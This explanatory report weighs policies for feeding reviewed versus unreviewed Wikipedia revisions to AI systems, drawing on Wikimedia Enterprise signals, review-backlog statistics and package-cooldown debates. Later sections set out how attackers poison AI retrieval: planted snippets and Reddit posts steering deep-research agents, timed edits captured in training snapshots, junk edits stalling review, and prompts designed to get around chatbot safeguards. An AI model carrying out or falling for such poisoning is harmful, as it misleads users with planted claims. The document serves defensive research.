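| Revert risk | Estimated probability that editors will revert the revision | Needs a different threshold on each wiki |
| No-index | Whether the page asks search engines not to list it | Applies to the article, not to the newest edit |
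| Protection | Who may edit the page, and until when | Differs between language editions |
| Editor history | Account age, number of edits, user groups, whether it is a bot | Describes the account, not the edit |

Records leave out most fields that have no value. If the software counts "false" as no value, as many programs do, a missing reviewed mark could mean that the revision is pending or that the page doesn't use review. Developers therefore need their own list of pages that use review.

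This costs little to try. In June, Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026) announced that free accounts could make 50,000 On-demand requests a month, up from 5,000. That is about 69 an hour, enough to check 17 pages every 15 minutes.

Wikimedia Enterprise leaves the choice of policy to its customers. Its document *What are Credibility Signals* stresses that the signals are not filters, rankings or judgements of good and bad edits. Its guide *Tuning Credibility Signals* covers where to set thresholds.

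### Keeping older copies

The feed contains the full text of only the latest revision. For the previous revision, a record includes only the identifier and length. To keep serving reviewed text while an edit is pending, a system must therefore have saved that text earlier or fetch it through Wikipedia's free interfaces, which have rate limits.

The recorded length is not much help in working out what changed. In the documentation's sample record, a bot reformats one archive link, yet the length falls from 305,917 characters to 240,501. The two figures may count different things, so a sudden drop doesn't necessarily mean that someone deleted much of the page.

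In the same record, the event was published in the stream 26 minutes after it was created. One sample can't establish the usual delay, but developers should measure it because it would apply to every revision they receive, reviewed or not.

Anyone who stores old text also has to delete some of it. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are the differences between the Realtime streaming event types* lists updates, deletions and visibility changes. Volunteers use visibility changes to hide unsafe information, such as someone's private details. A program that ignores these events could keep serving text that Wikipedia has withdrawn.

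None of these event types covers a review. If a reviewer approves a pending revision without changing it, the page gets no new revision, so the stream may send nothing. A hybrid system that relied on the stream alone could then treat approved text as pending until the next edit. To avoid this, it would have to regularly check the review status of pending pages.

### How the breaking-news flag works

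Wikimedia Enterprise added the breaking-news field in May 2024, along with revert risk and no-index, according to its *API Changelog*. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Breaking News {Content Integrity}* describes a plan to detect spikes in editing and, at first, to flag new articles for 24 hours. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigation*, the prototype left the flag on for a fixed day because finding the end of a spike is a separate problem.

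The developers then added rules to remove false positives. The rules, listed in a Wikimedia Phabricator ticket, excluded any article that had fewer than five edits or was created or moved into the encyclopedia more than 24 hours earlier. The article also needed another sign that it was news, such as a template whose name starts with "Current", which editors put on pages about unfolding events.

The flag therefore depends partly on how quickly a volunteer adds a template. According to another Wikimedia Phabricator ticket, this affects both speed and accuracy. The ticket lists the average time between creating an article and adding the template as an open question. The project aimed to catch all "big unforeseen" news in English. Wikimedia Enterprise lists sharing accuracy results among its work for early 2024, but the list includes no figures.

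Under the prototype's rules, the flag would never have appeared on the ferry company's page, because the article was months old when Lindt resigned. The same is true of the Maduro article, which received 647 edits in a week. Wikimedia's later descriptions of the flag are broader, and the current version may cover older pages, but a developer can't assume it does. A simple substitute is to count the edits in the past hour, which works on a page of any age.

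Local news may be another gap. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Open source the breaking news demo board*, a participant passed on a request from Wikipedia volunteers in Singapore to filter the demonstration board by country instead of language. Coverage of one event there may be spread over English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil editions.

### What a revert-risk score can and can't do

Wikimedia Enterprise illustrates its signals with a record for English Wikipedia's article on the 2024 Summer Olympics. An editor with 1,632 edits and an account almost two years old had tried to simplify a cell in the summary table. Page protection blocked edits by new and unregistered users, and 527 people had the page on their watchlists. The model predicted that the edit would be reverted, with a probability of 0.72.

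The editor's record and the score conflict, and a policy has to set which takes priority. The record doesn't show whether anyone reverted the edit, so the score may have been right. Even a revert wouldn't prove bad intent, since editors also undo well-meant changes to tables.

Whether 0.72 is a high score depends on the wiki. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run analysis to retrieve thresholds for high impact wikis*, foundation staff looked for the score on each of 19 wikis that would flag 15% of the edits that nobody reverted. That score ranged from 0.11 on Welsh Wikipedia to 0.94 on Malayalam Wikipedia. The last two columns below are calculated from the staff's published counts of correct and incorrect predictions.

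| Edition | Threshold | Reverted edits that the model flagged | Flagged edits that someone reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 0.11 | 52% | 41% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 0.42 | 96% | 31% |
| Hausa | 0.48 | 32% | 3% |
| Turkish | 0.61 | 85% | 42% |
| Simple English | 0.91 | 61% | 41% |

An edit that scored 0.72 would count as risky on Turkish Wikipedia but safe on Simple English Wikipedia, because the two wikis have different thresholds. A hybrid policy that let through unreviewed edits scoring below the threshold would do fairly well on Turkish Wikipedia, which uses FlaggedRevs. Editors there reverted 11% of all edits in the sample but only 2% of those below the threshold. On Hausa Wikipedia, the same method would let through two thirds of the edits that people later reverted.

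The 15% error rate has a larger effect when several edits are pending. The hybrid in the ferry example served a pending revision only if every pending edit up to that point had a low risk. If each good edit has an independent 85% chance of passing, three good edits all pass 61% of the time, five pass 44% of the time and ten pass 20% of the time. The rule therefore withholds the most text on busy pages, where users most need updates. (Scores on one page probably rise and fall together, which would make the real decline less steep.)

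A developer could avoid this problem by scoring the combined difference between the reviewed and latest revisions. But the model was designed to score single edits, so the developer would need to test whether it works on ten edits combined.

### An earlier plan for ready-made feeds

Wikimedia once considered making these choices for its customers. In *Okapi*, RBrounley_WMF (2020) proposed five versions of each wiki, from an unchecked raw feed to a "safest" version. The software would combine review marks, older machine-learned edit scores called ORES, the editor's number of past edits, and how long the edit had stood.

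| Feed | ORES threshold | Wait after passing the threshold | Wait before trusting an anonymous edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshest | 0.5 | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Fresher | 0.6 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Safer | 0.67 | 3 hours | 12 hours |
| Safest | 0.7 | 6 hours | 1 day |

An unregistered user added news of Jonas Pohl's appointment at 13:10. If only the last column applied, the news would have entered the two fresher feeds at 13:40 and 14:10, and the two safer feeds only after the review at 16:30. The fraudulent refund link from 14:20 would have entered the fresher feeds at 14:50 and 15:20, over an hour before the reviewer deleted it.

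Wikimedia's researchers objected to the plan's numbers. One asked why the plan set the threshold for trusting a user at 50 edits rather than 40 or 30. Another was confident that a six-hour wait for every project was wrong, because the right delay would depend on page views, the number of editors, and the number of people watching the page. A third pointed out that an anonymous user with 100 edits is often several people sharing one IP address.

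The researchers objected more fundamentally to names such as "safe", which could have legal implications. What counts as safe also depends on how the text is used, since a wrong football score and a wrong release date for a vaccine do different amounts of harm. ORES could detect spam and racial slurs, but no such model could determine whether a date was right. The researchers suggested giving customers the separate measurements and letting them set their own rules, which is essentially how the service works now.

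They also noted that nobody had evaluated the plan. RBrounley_WMF suggested checking whether known vandalism got into each feed, but another participant replied that vandalised revisions were hard to collect without using the same scores the test was meant to assess. Anyone building a hybrid policy today has the same problem and would need people to judge a sample of edits by hand.

### Reviewed or 90 days old

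English Wikipedia already applies a hybrid rule to new articles. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* explains that a new article carries a no-index mark, which asks search engines not to list it, until a volunteer patrols it or it is 90 days old. Patrolling means checking that the article conforms to Wikipedia's core content policies.

An AI system that finds pages through a search engine has the same delay if the engine follows the no-index mark. A system that fetches Wikipedia pages directly has no such delay, but it can apply the same rule by reading the no-index field. Either way, the rule covers only an article's first appearance. Later edits need no approval, so the rule wouldn't have stopped the planted refund link on the ferry company's page.

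The patrol backlog determines how much protection the rule gives. If volunteers patrol nearly every new article within days, few articles reach the 90-day limit unpatrolled, but if they fall far behind, many become visible at 90 days without having been patrolled.

A developer could apply "reviewed or aged" to revisions instead of articles by serving the newest one that either has a reviewed mark or has stood for 24 hours. This would put a limit on the long waits that cause most of the staleness. The percentiles on German Wikipedia's statistics page imply that, with no wait longer than 24 hours, the mean would be at most about five and a half hours instead of 26 hours 42 minutes. On a page that gets one such edit every ten days, the share of time with an edit held back would fall from 10.5% to about 2.3%. (These figures have the same doubts attached as the page they come from.)

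On Russian Wikipedia, by contrast, most of the backlog would qualify under the rule immediately because it is far older than 24 hours, even though no reviewer has looked at it.

### Using the latest revision only for time-sensitive questions

The simplest hybrid policy depends on the question:

1. Software judges whether the answer could have changed recently. "Who runs the company?" qualifies, while "When was it founded?" doesn't.
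2. For a time-sensitive question, the system serves the latest revision, labelled as unreviewed.
3. For any other question, it serves the reviewed revision.

On the event day in the earlier model, 60% of reviewed-only answers were stale. Suppose the software recognises 90% of the questions behind them and wrongly treats 10% of the other questions as time-sensitive. It then sends 58% of all questions to the latest revision. If poisoned answers are equally likely for every kind of question, and one does 30 times as much harm as a stale answer, the result is:

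| Policy | Stale answers | Poisoned answers | Harm per 100 questions, in stale answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest revision | 0% | 2.5% | 75 |
| Reviewed only | 60% | 1.5% | 105 |
| Latest for time-sensitive questions | 6% | 2.1% | 68 |

With these invented inputs, the hybrid does the least harm when a poisoned answer is between about 14 and 93 times as bad as a stale one. This advantage depends on the software recognising the right questions. If it recognises only half of them, the harm rises to 85, which is worse than always serving the latest revision.

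They are hard to recognise because users don't always mention the thing that has changed. Someone who asks for help writing a complaint to the ferry company needs the chief executive's name as much as someone who asks who the chief executive is. *BlindToChange*, described in the previous section, found that models have the same difficulty when deciding whether to search.

Software could instead compare the two revisions and use the latest one only when the passage that answers the question differs. This works correctly for the complaint letter, but at 14:30 it also uses the latest revision for a question about refunds, because the planted sentence is what differs. Choosing the revision from the question alone would probably have given that user the reviewed text.

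### Adding a labelled list of pending changes

Another option is to give the model both versions in a form that keeps them apart:

1. The system fetches the reviewed revision and the latest one.
2. Software finds the passages that differ and ignores changes that only affect spelling or layout.
3. The model receives the full reviewed text, followed by a list of the remaining changes, each with its time and the label "unreviewed".
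4. Instructions tell the model to answer from the reviewed text and to report relevant changes as unconfirmed.

At 13:30 a user would learn that the reviewed page names Lindt, and that an unreviewed edit from 20 minutes earlier names Pohl as her successor. The user would get most of the news without it being stated as fact. The list of unreviewed changes should show only the net difference from the reviewed version, because listing every edit would add 28 entries an hour for a page like the one on Renée Good.

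The design still exposes the model to everything in the list. A label doesn't stop a hidden instruction from reaching the model, and a user who wants a refund may follow a link labeled "unconfirmed" anyway.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how models treat text labelled "unreviewed". The closest evidence comes from the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, in which notes about whether a text was current affected some models much more than others.

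Even a model that always responded to the label couldn't use it to separate true edits from false ones, because both would carry it. In the invented replay test, if the label made the model ignore a random half of the pending text, the model would lose 30 of the 60 needed updates and avoid 5 of the 10 errors, the same ratio of 6 as before. The label is mainly useful for letting the model tell the user that pending text may be wrong.

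A warning about unreviewed text helps only if the user pays attention to it. Kuznetsov, Novotny and colleagues, in *Templates and Trust-o-meters*, ran experiments on indicators of trust for Wikipedia readers, including a "trust gauge" displayed with explanations of its score. Even a strong effect in those experiments might not carry over to a warning about one sentence in a chatbot's answer, because the gauge rates a whole article. A direct test would show people the same answer with and without the warning, include a false claim half the time, and ask what they would do next.

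### Requiring independent confirmation

A stricter policy looks outside Wikipedia before using a pending edit:

1. Software compares the two revisions and turns each difference into a claim, such as "Jonas Pohl is now chief executive".
2. It searches news sites and official sources for the claim.
3. It discards copies of Wikipedia and reports that merely repeat one another.
4. The model receives the claim only if enough independent sources remain.

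Checking unreviewed text against news coverage can recover any update the press has covered, and it stops a planted refund link that appears nowhere else. It does little for minor facts that only a Wikipedia editor has recorded, and each check takes time and money. It also can't catch a mistake that several newspapers copied from the same press release, unless the software recognises their common origin.

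A pending edit shows the system what to search for, which is useful when the user's question gives no hint that something has changed. A system preparing the complaint letter would have no reason to look for a resignation until the pending edit mentioned one. Once the system finds sources that confirm the edit, it can often answer from those sources instead.

The check depends on how well the model searches. Some of the models in *LiveNewsBench* searched poorly, and when a search fails under this policy, a true update stays out. Attackers can also plant the same claim on several websites, so the software needs to consider who controls the sources as well as how many there are.

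### Waiting a fixed time

The last design, the aged-revision policy from the ferry example, needs neither reviewers nor a search. It eventually recovers every update, but none during the first hours of an event.

Such waits are best known from the software package cooldowns mentioned earlier. Many projects install new versions automatically. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* points out that this may leave the community less time to detect a malicious package before other projects adopt it.

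*We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Willison, 2025) summarises William Woodruff's case for waiting to upgrade. People usually spot a malicious release of a widely used package quickly, so the attack often has only a few hours to work, and projects that upgrade on the day of release are most at risk. Woodruff accepts that waiting won't stop every attacker.

The idea spread quickly among package tools. Willison (2026) lists five that added a minimum age or a cut-off date between October 2025 and February 2026, including npm for JavaScript and pip for Python. One of them, uv, also lets developers set exceptions for particular packages. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, reports a proposal that every tool should support a delay setting, such as seven days. Waiting a few days does little harm to most software projects, but a seven-day delay would be useless for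 news.

The figure of a few hours applies to attacks that people notice. Accidental security flaws, which nobody announces, last far longer. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first release of a vulnerable version and the publication of the flaw in a public database. Critical flaws took at least as long as minor ones. A seven-day wait would do almost nothing to keep such flaws out, and a fixed wait probably misses subtle bad edits on wikis in the same way.

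Some developers doubt that waiting is a solution. insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, agrees with Woodruff that waiting is easy, but not that it is free or very effective. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, argues that people who wait rely on others who don't. Those others install the bad release first, get hacked and raise the alarm. If all projects waited a week, an attack might just surface a week later.

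Supporters reply that detection doesn't depend entirely on victims. According to Nesbitt, the delay gives the community and security companies time to examine a release, which they can do without installing it in a working product. This reply is convincing to the extent that someone examines new releases, so it is much weaker for an obscure package that no company scans.

The free-rider objection is weaker for wikis. On English Wikipedia, editors and readers see the latest revision whatever AI companies do, so an AI system that waits for review doesn't reduce the number of people checking new edits. That could change if readers got their answers from AI systems and stopped visiting Wikipedia. On German Wikipedia, logged-out readers see the reviewed revision by default, so fewer people come across pending text.

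Hours are a poor measure of how much attention a page gets. An article about a flooded town may go a day with hardly any visitors, while a thousand people may read a news page within minutes. A developer could set the wait in views instead. For the article about the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier, a 1,000-view wait would have been about a day long before the Hegseth incident, but 11 minutes long at the height of the dispute.

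Counting views would shorten the delay during news events, when delays matter most. But most viewers aren't looking for errors, and automated visits could inflate the count. A researcher in the *Okapi* discussion suggested a better measure, the number of people who have the page on their watchlist and have visited it recently. The Enterprise feed gives the number of watchers but not how many are active.

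### The ferry question with a confirmation rule

Suppose the system requires two independent sources, and someone asks at 14:30 who runs the ferry company and how to get a refund. The system has stored the reviewed revision, which names Lindt and gives the company's real refund page. The feed has since delivered two newer revisions, neither marked as reviewed.

The software finds two differences and searches for each. The company posted a notice of Pohl's appointment at 13:05, and a local newspaper published an interview with him at 13:50. No other site mentions the new refund address, and the company's site gives a different one. The model therefore receives the reviewed text, the confirmed claim about Pohl and the two sources, but not the planted sentence about refunds. It names Pohl and sends the user to the real refund page.

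The system would still have told someone who asked at 13:30 that Lindt was in charge, because only one source existed. It was wrong for 40 minutes, compared with three hours and twenty minutes under the reviewed-only policy. The second source was unnecessary for this fact, since a company's own notice is good evidence of who runs it. Accepting one first-hand source for appointments would have removed the delay, but the system would then also have accepted a false appointment posted by anyone who broke into the company's website.

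At 16:30 the reviewer deletes the planted sentence. This creates a new revision, so the feed sends an update and the system can replace its stored copy. If there had been nothing to delete, the reviewer could have approved the page without editing it, and the system might have kept searching for confirmation of text a person had already checked.

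## Attacks on text that reaches the model before review

In the last ferry example, the system withheld the fraudulent refund link because no other website repeated it. An attacker who knew the rule could post the link on other websites too. Attackers can find some way around every policy, and the harm a policy prevents depends partly on how hard it is to get around.

### A simulated attack on research agents

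The most detailed measurements are of deep-research agents, AI systems that split a question into parts, run many web searches and write a report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested whether a few words on one public page could get an invented product or business into these reports. They used 176 questions on 11 topics, including brunch in Detroit, antivirus software and cancelling an internet contract.

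Pages that the public can write to made up 17% to 23% of the pages that three open systems retrieved. The same pages often came up for different questions, so an attacker doesn't need to guess a user's exact wording. One system, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions about two vacuum cleaners.

For each topic, the researchers chose the public page that each system had retrieved most often. When that page appeared in the search results, their software added about 13 words promoting an invented name to its snippet, without changing anything on the live web. If the search didn't return the page, the agent received its normal results.

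| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the added words reached the agent | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Reports with the invented name, as a share of those runs | 51% | 49% | 38% |
| Reports with the invented name, as a share of all runs | 31% | 37% | 22% |

The study's abstract presents the 38% to 51% as a share of all reports, but the middle row covers only runs where the agent received the added words. The bottom row is closer to what users would experience.

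A typical snippet has about 25 words, so the addition made up a large part of what the agent read from that page. In practice, the search engine chooses the snippet and might leave out the planted sentence, so the researchers also tested full Reddit threads, adding about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per topic. The addition was at most 4% of the retrieved text, but the invented name appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports.

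When the planted text reached the agent, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. In a separate test with 460 questions adapted from forums about supplements and similar substances, Co-STORM received the planted text 99 times and named a nonexistent compound in 46 reports (10% of the total).

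The earlier model counted every answer that drew on poisoned text as poisoned. If only about half of those answers repeat the poisoned text, as with Co-STORM, review prevents half as many poisoned answers, and the event-day break-even ratio rises from 60 to about 120. This adjustment is rough because adding a restaurant to a list is different from replacing a chief executive's name.

All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The researchers didn't attack commercial systems, because that would have meant publishing false text, but they did count those systems' citations. User-generated content made up 12.1% of citations by Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (3 of 748) by OpenAI's equivalent, so the risk may differ greatly between products.

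Zhang and colleagues did not test rules for choosing revisions or measure how long planted text survives moderation. A moderator may delete a comment before a search engine copies it, and a reviewed-only system would ignore a pending Wikipedia edit. The 57% to 76% is therefore the share of questions that a well-chosen page can reach, and a real attack would probably reach fewer.

### What each policy encourages

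Attackers are likely to adapt to whatever rule a system uses:

| Policy | What keeps a bad edit from the model | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Latest revision | Only quick removal | No change needed |
| Reviewed revision only | Approval by a reviewer, or the writer's own trusted status | Become a trusted editor, or hold up other people's updates |
| Aged revision | Removal within the waiting period | Write something plausible enough to last |
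| Hybrid | The conditions for using unreviewed text | Make the page meet them, for example by looking like news |

Under any of these policies, an attacker can also leave the wiki and use a website that the policy doesn't cover.

An earlier form of the problem affected training data. In 2023, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* described how someone could time a malicious Wikipedia edit so that a periodic snapshot captured it. The bad text would then stay in the snapshot even after volunteers removed it from the page.

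### Becoming a trusted editor

Automatic review would let an attacker with trusted status get text into a system limited to reviewed versions without anyone else reading it. On German Wikipedia, gaining even the lower trusted level took at least 30 days and a record of acceptable edits. That process is too slow for a fraud meant to last a week, but it might suit a company that expects to benefit for years.

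No published case seems to show anyone earning this status to influence AI answers, but the Zhemao hoaxes show how long false text can last when other editors trust its writer. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* describes how a woman using that name wrote 206 articles of invented history on Chinese Wikipedia and contributed to hundreds more. She posed as a diplomat's daughter with a degree in Russian history and used at least four accounts that lent one another credibility.

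The hoaxes lasted for more than ten years, until a novelist looked into a supposed silver mine at Kashin in 2022. He noticed that the Russian articles on the subject were shorter or didn't exist, and that a footnote about medieval mining cited a paper on automated mining in the 21st century. By then editors had made one of the hoaxer's articles a featured article, a status that requires much closer checking than an ordinary review.

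Zhemao wasn't trying to influence AI systems, and she relied on her reputation instead of an automatic-review right. Her case therefore documents the deception this route needs, but we can only infer that someone could use it against an AI system limited to reviewed versions. The case also shows that waiting doesn't always filter out false text, because text that has stood for ten years passes any rule that sets a minimum age for revisions.

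A stricter policy could require someone other than the writer to approve each edit. The earlier German page gets one untrusted edit every ten days. If trusted editors also made one every ten days, and every edit waited the mean of 26 hours 42 minutes, the share of time with an edit pending would rise from 10.5% to about 20%. The real share could be much higher, because trusted editors' edits skip the review queue and a second person may never look at them.

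It would take less work to apply extra checks only to certain trusted edits, such as those that change payment links or come from accounts with short histories. These checks might catch a new promotional account but would do little against someone like Zhemao, who had edited for years.

Checking the cited sources would have helped more in Zhemao's case. Comparing language editions also exposed the Kashin mine hoax, but agreement between editions isn't independent confirmation, because translation can spread a false claim as easily as a true one. Volunteers had translated one of Zhemao's articles into English, Arabic and Russian.

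### Making a page look like news

If a hybrid system uses the latest revision during news events, attackers have a reason to make an ordinary page look like news. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, one aim of Wikimedia's breaking-news flag is to deliver new articles to data customers faster. The flag's design relies partly on spikes in editing, which an attacker could create.

No published experiment or documented case appears to show someone making a burst of edits to get an AI system to read unreviewed text, so the risk is inferred from the design. The prototype also requires another sign of news, which makes a false alarm less likely. A sudden burst of edits on an obscure page also attracts volunteers, who may remove the planted text before the system copies it.

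An attacker would probably find it easier to wait for a real event, when the system would already be reading the latest revision and many more people would be asking questions.

The best defence is to require evidence from outside the wiki before using unreviewed text, but this delays its use. A system that waited for the first full *New York Times* story on the 2011 earthquake, for example, would have been more than an hour and a half behind Japanese Wikipedia, although it could have accepted an official earthquake notice much sooner.

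The system can also limit which changes it accepts during an event. News of a resignation is a good reason to accept a confirmed change of chief executive, but not a new refund address on the same page. The software must therefore check each claim separately, as in the confirmation design described earlier.

### How dates influence models

A recent date can give unreviewed text an advantage even without a breaking-news flag. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) examined this in reranking, where a model reorders search results before another model writes the answer.

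In one experiment, seven models ranked 100 passages for each of 129 search queries. The researchers then added invented publication dates, dating the top passage 1926 and each lower passage one year later, up to 2025 for the last. When the models ranked the passages again, the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, and one passage moved 95 places. Larger models generally changed their rankings less than smaller ones from the same company.

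In another test, the researchers took pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They added a 1980 date to the passage each model preferred and a 2025 date to the other. Llama-3-8B then switched its choice in 25% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B in 9%.

These tests probably overstate the preference for new text. The oldest dates all started at the top of the list, so any reshuffling would have made the top ten newer, even if the models had ignored the dates. Similarly, every changed choice in the second test counted as a switch to the newer passage. The experiments didn't include a comparison with the same date on all passages, which would have measured how much the added text alone changed the results.

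*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) gave models two conflicting revisions and kept their text and timestamps fixed. It found that changing only a separate collection date, the date on which a system collected the page, could change the answer. That date doesn't establish when a fact changed, so a developer who supplies two revisions should be careful about which dates to include and how to label them.

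*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models used recency to settle conflicts more consistently than they used statements about a source's reliability. In the hybrid design that adds a labelled list of pending changes, the model may therefore give more weight to an edit's recent date than to its "unreviewed" label, although the study didn't test wiki labels.

Models give some weight to who published a claim. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 11 of 13 models preferred both types of institutional source to both types of individual source. This preference may protect users from some forum posts, but it doesn't help models choose between two revisions of the same Wikipedia article.

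On a wiki, a rule that prefers the newest text favours whoever edited last, including an attacker. Checking for false dates wouldn't stop a planted edit, because its recent date would be genuine. Preferring the newest text is still often sensible, because it can prevent errors caused by outdated text. Ahmed and colleagues tested such a rule under idealised conditions, in which the current document always had the correct date. The number of correct answers overturned by outdated text fell from 16 of 66 to none for GPT-4o, and from 27 of 77 to none for Claude.

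Live AI search services also tend to cite fairly new pages. For questions about cars, *Navigating the Shift* (2026) reports that pages cited by AI services had median ages of 148 to 217 days, compared with 493 days for Google search. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) reports median ages from 5.1 months for Claude to 8.0 months for ChatGPT.

None of this establishes that the dates caused the choices, because newer pages may have had better information. The age of cited pages also varies with the type of question. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), the median cited page was 18 days old for the most time-sensitive questions and 101 days old for the least. Even 18 days is far longer than a typical review delay of a few hours, so these figures are more useful for understanding which pages a system chooses than for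 deciding which revision it should read.

### Keeping the reviewed page out of date

An attacker may also want an AI system to keep using old text. For example, a company with a favourable reviewed page might benefit if news of a scandal stayed in the review queue. One way to cause this delay is to add a junk edit, which holds up trusted editors' later updates until someone reviews it.

Nobody seems to have demonstrated or documented this as an attack on an AI system. The review rules imply that it is possible. Russian Wikipedia's backlog shows that pages can stay out of date for years even without an attacker.

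Suppose a German page normally gets one edit that needs review every ten days, and someone starts adding a junk edit every day. With the mean wait of 26 hours 42 minutes, the page would have an edit pending 55% of the time instead of 10%, according to the formula for batched reviews. About 55% of trusted editors' updates would then have to wait.

Reviewers would probably notice the repeated junk and respond faster. If they cleared the page within four hours on average, an edit would be pending about 15% of the time. The attack would also add little delay to an unregistered user's update, which has to wait for review anyway.

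Some hybrid policies have the same weakness. In the original ferry example, the hybrid system accepted the news about Pohl because that edit came before the fraudulent one. If the fraudulent edit had arrived at 13:05, every later revision would have included a high-risk pending edit, so the system would have kept naming Lindt until the review at 16:30, as the reviewed-only system did.

Reviewers can clear obvious junk quickly by reverting to the last accepted revision, but this also removes any useful edits made since then. They can restore those edits if they notice them. Restricting who may edit the page stops repeated junk from new accounts, but it also blocks outsiders' corrections.

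The better defence for an AI system is to assess each changed passage separately, so that one bad edit doesn't hold back an unrelated update. A confirmation rule or a time limit on waiting could then release the update before a reviewer checks it, though the time limit might also release the bad edit.

Under an aged-revision policy, timing each passage separately would likewise limit a delay like the one in the Hegseth dispute to the disputed text.

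### Moving to sites without review

Targeting sites other than Wikipedia is the attack route with the most evidence. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it in simulation, mostly on Reddit, which supplied 54% to 71% of the user-generated pages that the three systems retrieved. Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora together supplied only 6% to 9%, so Wikipedia accounted for at most about 1.6% of all the pages that any one system retrieved.

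Wikipedia's share was probably so low because the researchers chose topics where people value community advice and where manipulation could be profitable. An encyclopedia is little help in finding a Mexican restaurant in Austin, but it may well be a source for a question about who runs a ferry company.

Answers to political questions also draw on sites where anyone can post. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, collected 4,200 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to 280 questions about politics in Japan and the United States. About 30% of the citations went to sites where anyone who registers can publish, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs. The answers followed these sources less closely than others, so the sources may have influenced the answers less than their share of citations suggests.

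Companies have already acted on this incentive. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that the moderators of Reddit's biohacking forum were banning new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said companies were using the forum to influence AI search. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* adds that Wikipedia editors have also noticed promotional text meant for AI systems. The reports don't show how many of these attempts changed an answer.

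An attacker may not need a public forum. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI* describes how live assistants repeated an invented claim from a reporter's own website within a day. A rival's later attempt failed, possibly because her page had less support from other sites. Assistants also often cite pages controlled by brands. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* reports that these pages' share of cited links ranged from 13.8% for Gemini to 39.3% for ChatGPT. Most of these pages may be honest, but no independent editor has to approve them.

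When attackers move to other sites, reviewing Wikipedia text has less benefit, but the freshness cost stays the same. If half of the poisoned answers that review would have prevented reached users through other sites instead, the original event-day break-even ratio would rise from 60 to 120. If nine in ten did, it would rise to 600. Nobody has measured the share, which probably varies by topic. A company selling supplements has more reason to move to Reddit than a vandal who wants to deface a particular Wikipedia article.

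### Blocking public-edit sites

The simplest response is to exclude such sites altogether. Zhang and colleagues ran Co-STORM on all 176 questions with and without eight domains, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia:

| Average per report | All sources | Eight domains blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
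| Source diversity | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Blocking those domains stops text planted on them from reaching the system. The measured loss was small, but the researchers warn that their measures are not very sensitive to a change of sources. The quality score mostly reflects how well the language model combines information. The diversity score, which compares the meaning of the source texts, doesn't fully capture what is distinctive about informal, first-person accounts.

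The quality score also measured coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, but not whether the facts were correct and current. A report could score well even if it listed as chief executive someone who had resigned that morning. The test therefore doesn't measure how much current information blocking loses, which could be a lot if a forum or wiki had the news first.

Blocking whole domains also removes reviewed Wikipedia text along with unreviewed comments, while the attacker's own website and any public forum not on the blocklist stay accessible. When Co-STORM lost sources, it didn't run more searches to replace them.

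Filtering individual passages would preserve more useful material, but the filters the researchers tried didn't work well. Three standard measures of unusual text separated planted passages from ordinary posts only slightly better than chance. The planted text was more fluent than the real posts, so a filter that removed awkward writing would have discarded real posts instead. Checking the finished reports didn't help either, because one added recommendation left most of the text unchanged.

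A more selective policy would limit which claims each type of source can support. A forum thread could support the claim that passengers have complained about slow refunds, but a refund address would have to come from the ferry company's own site. This would stop a fraudulent link posted on Wikipedia or Reddit, but not one placed on the company's site by an attacker who broke into it. The policy still needs testing, including on events where the first accurate report comes from an ordinary passenger.

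## Audits of AI assistants on breaking news

In an audit, testers question finished products that have the same search tools and safety rules ordinary users get. The tests cover real events and real websites, including the unreviewed sites that attackers prefer, but the testers have little control over what the assistant reads.

### Fewer refusals, more false answers

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, regularly tests leading chatbots on ten false claims spreading online. NewsGuard's staff write three prompts for each claim: a neutral one, one worded as if the claim were true, and one meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025).

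NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gives the figures in the first two rows below for ten chatbots. The third row is the remainder.

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

False answers nearly doubled, rising by 17 percentage points, but correct answers also rose, by 14 points. With the scoring used in the HoH experiments (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a false answer), the average score hardly changed, going from 0.33 in 2024 to 0.30 in 2025.

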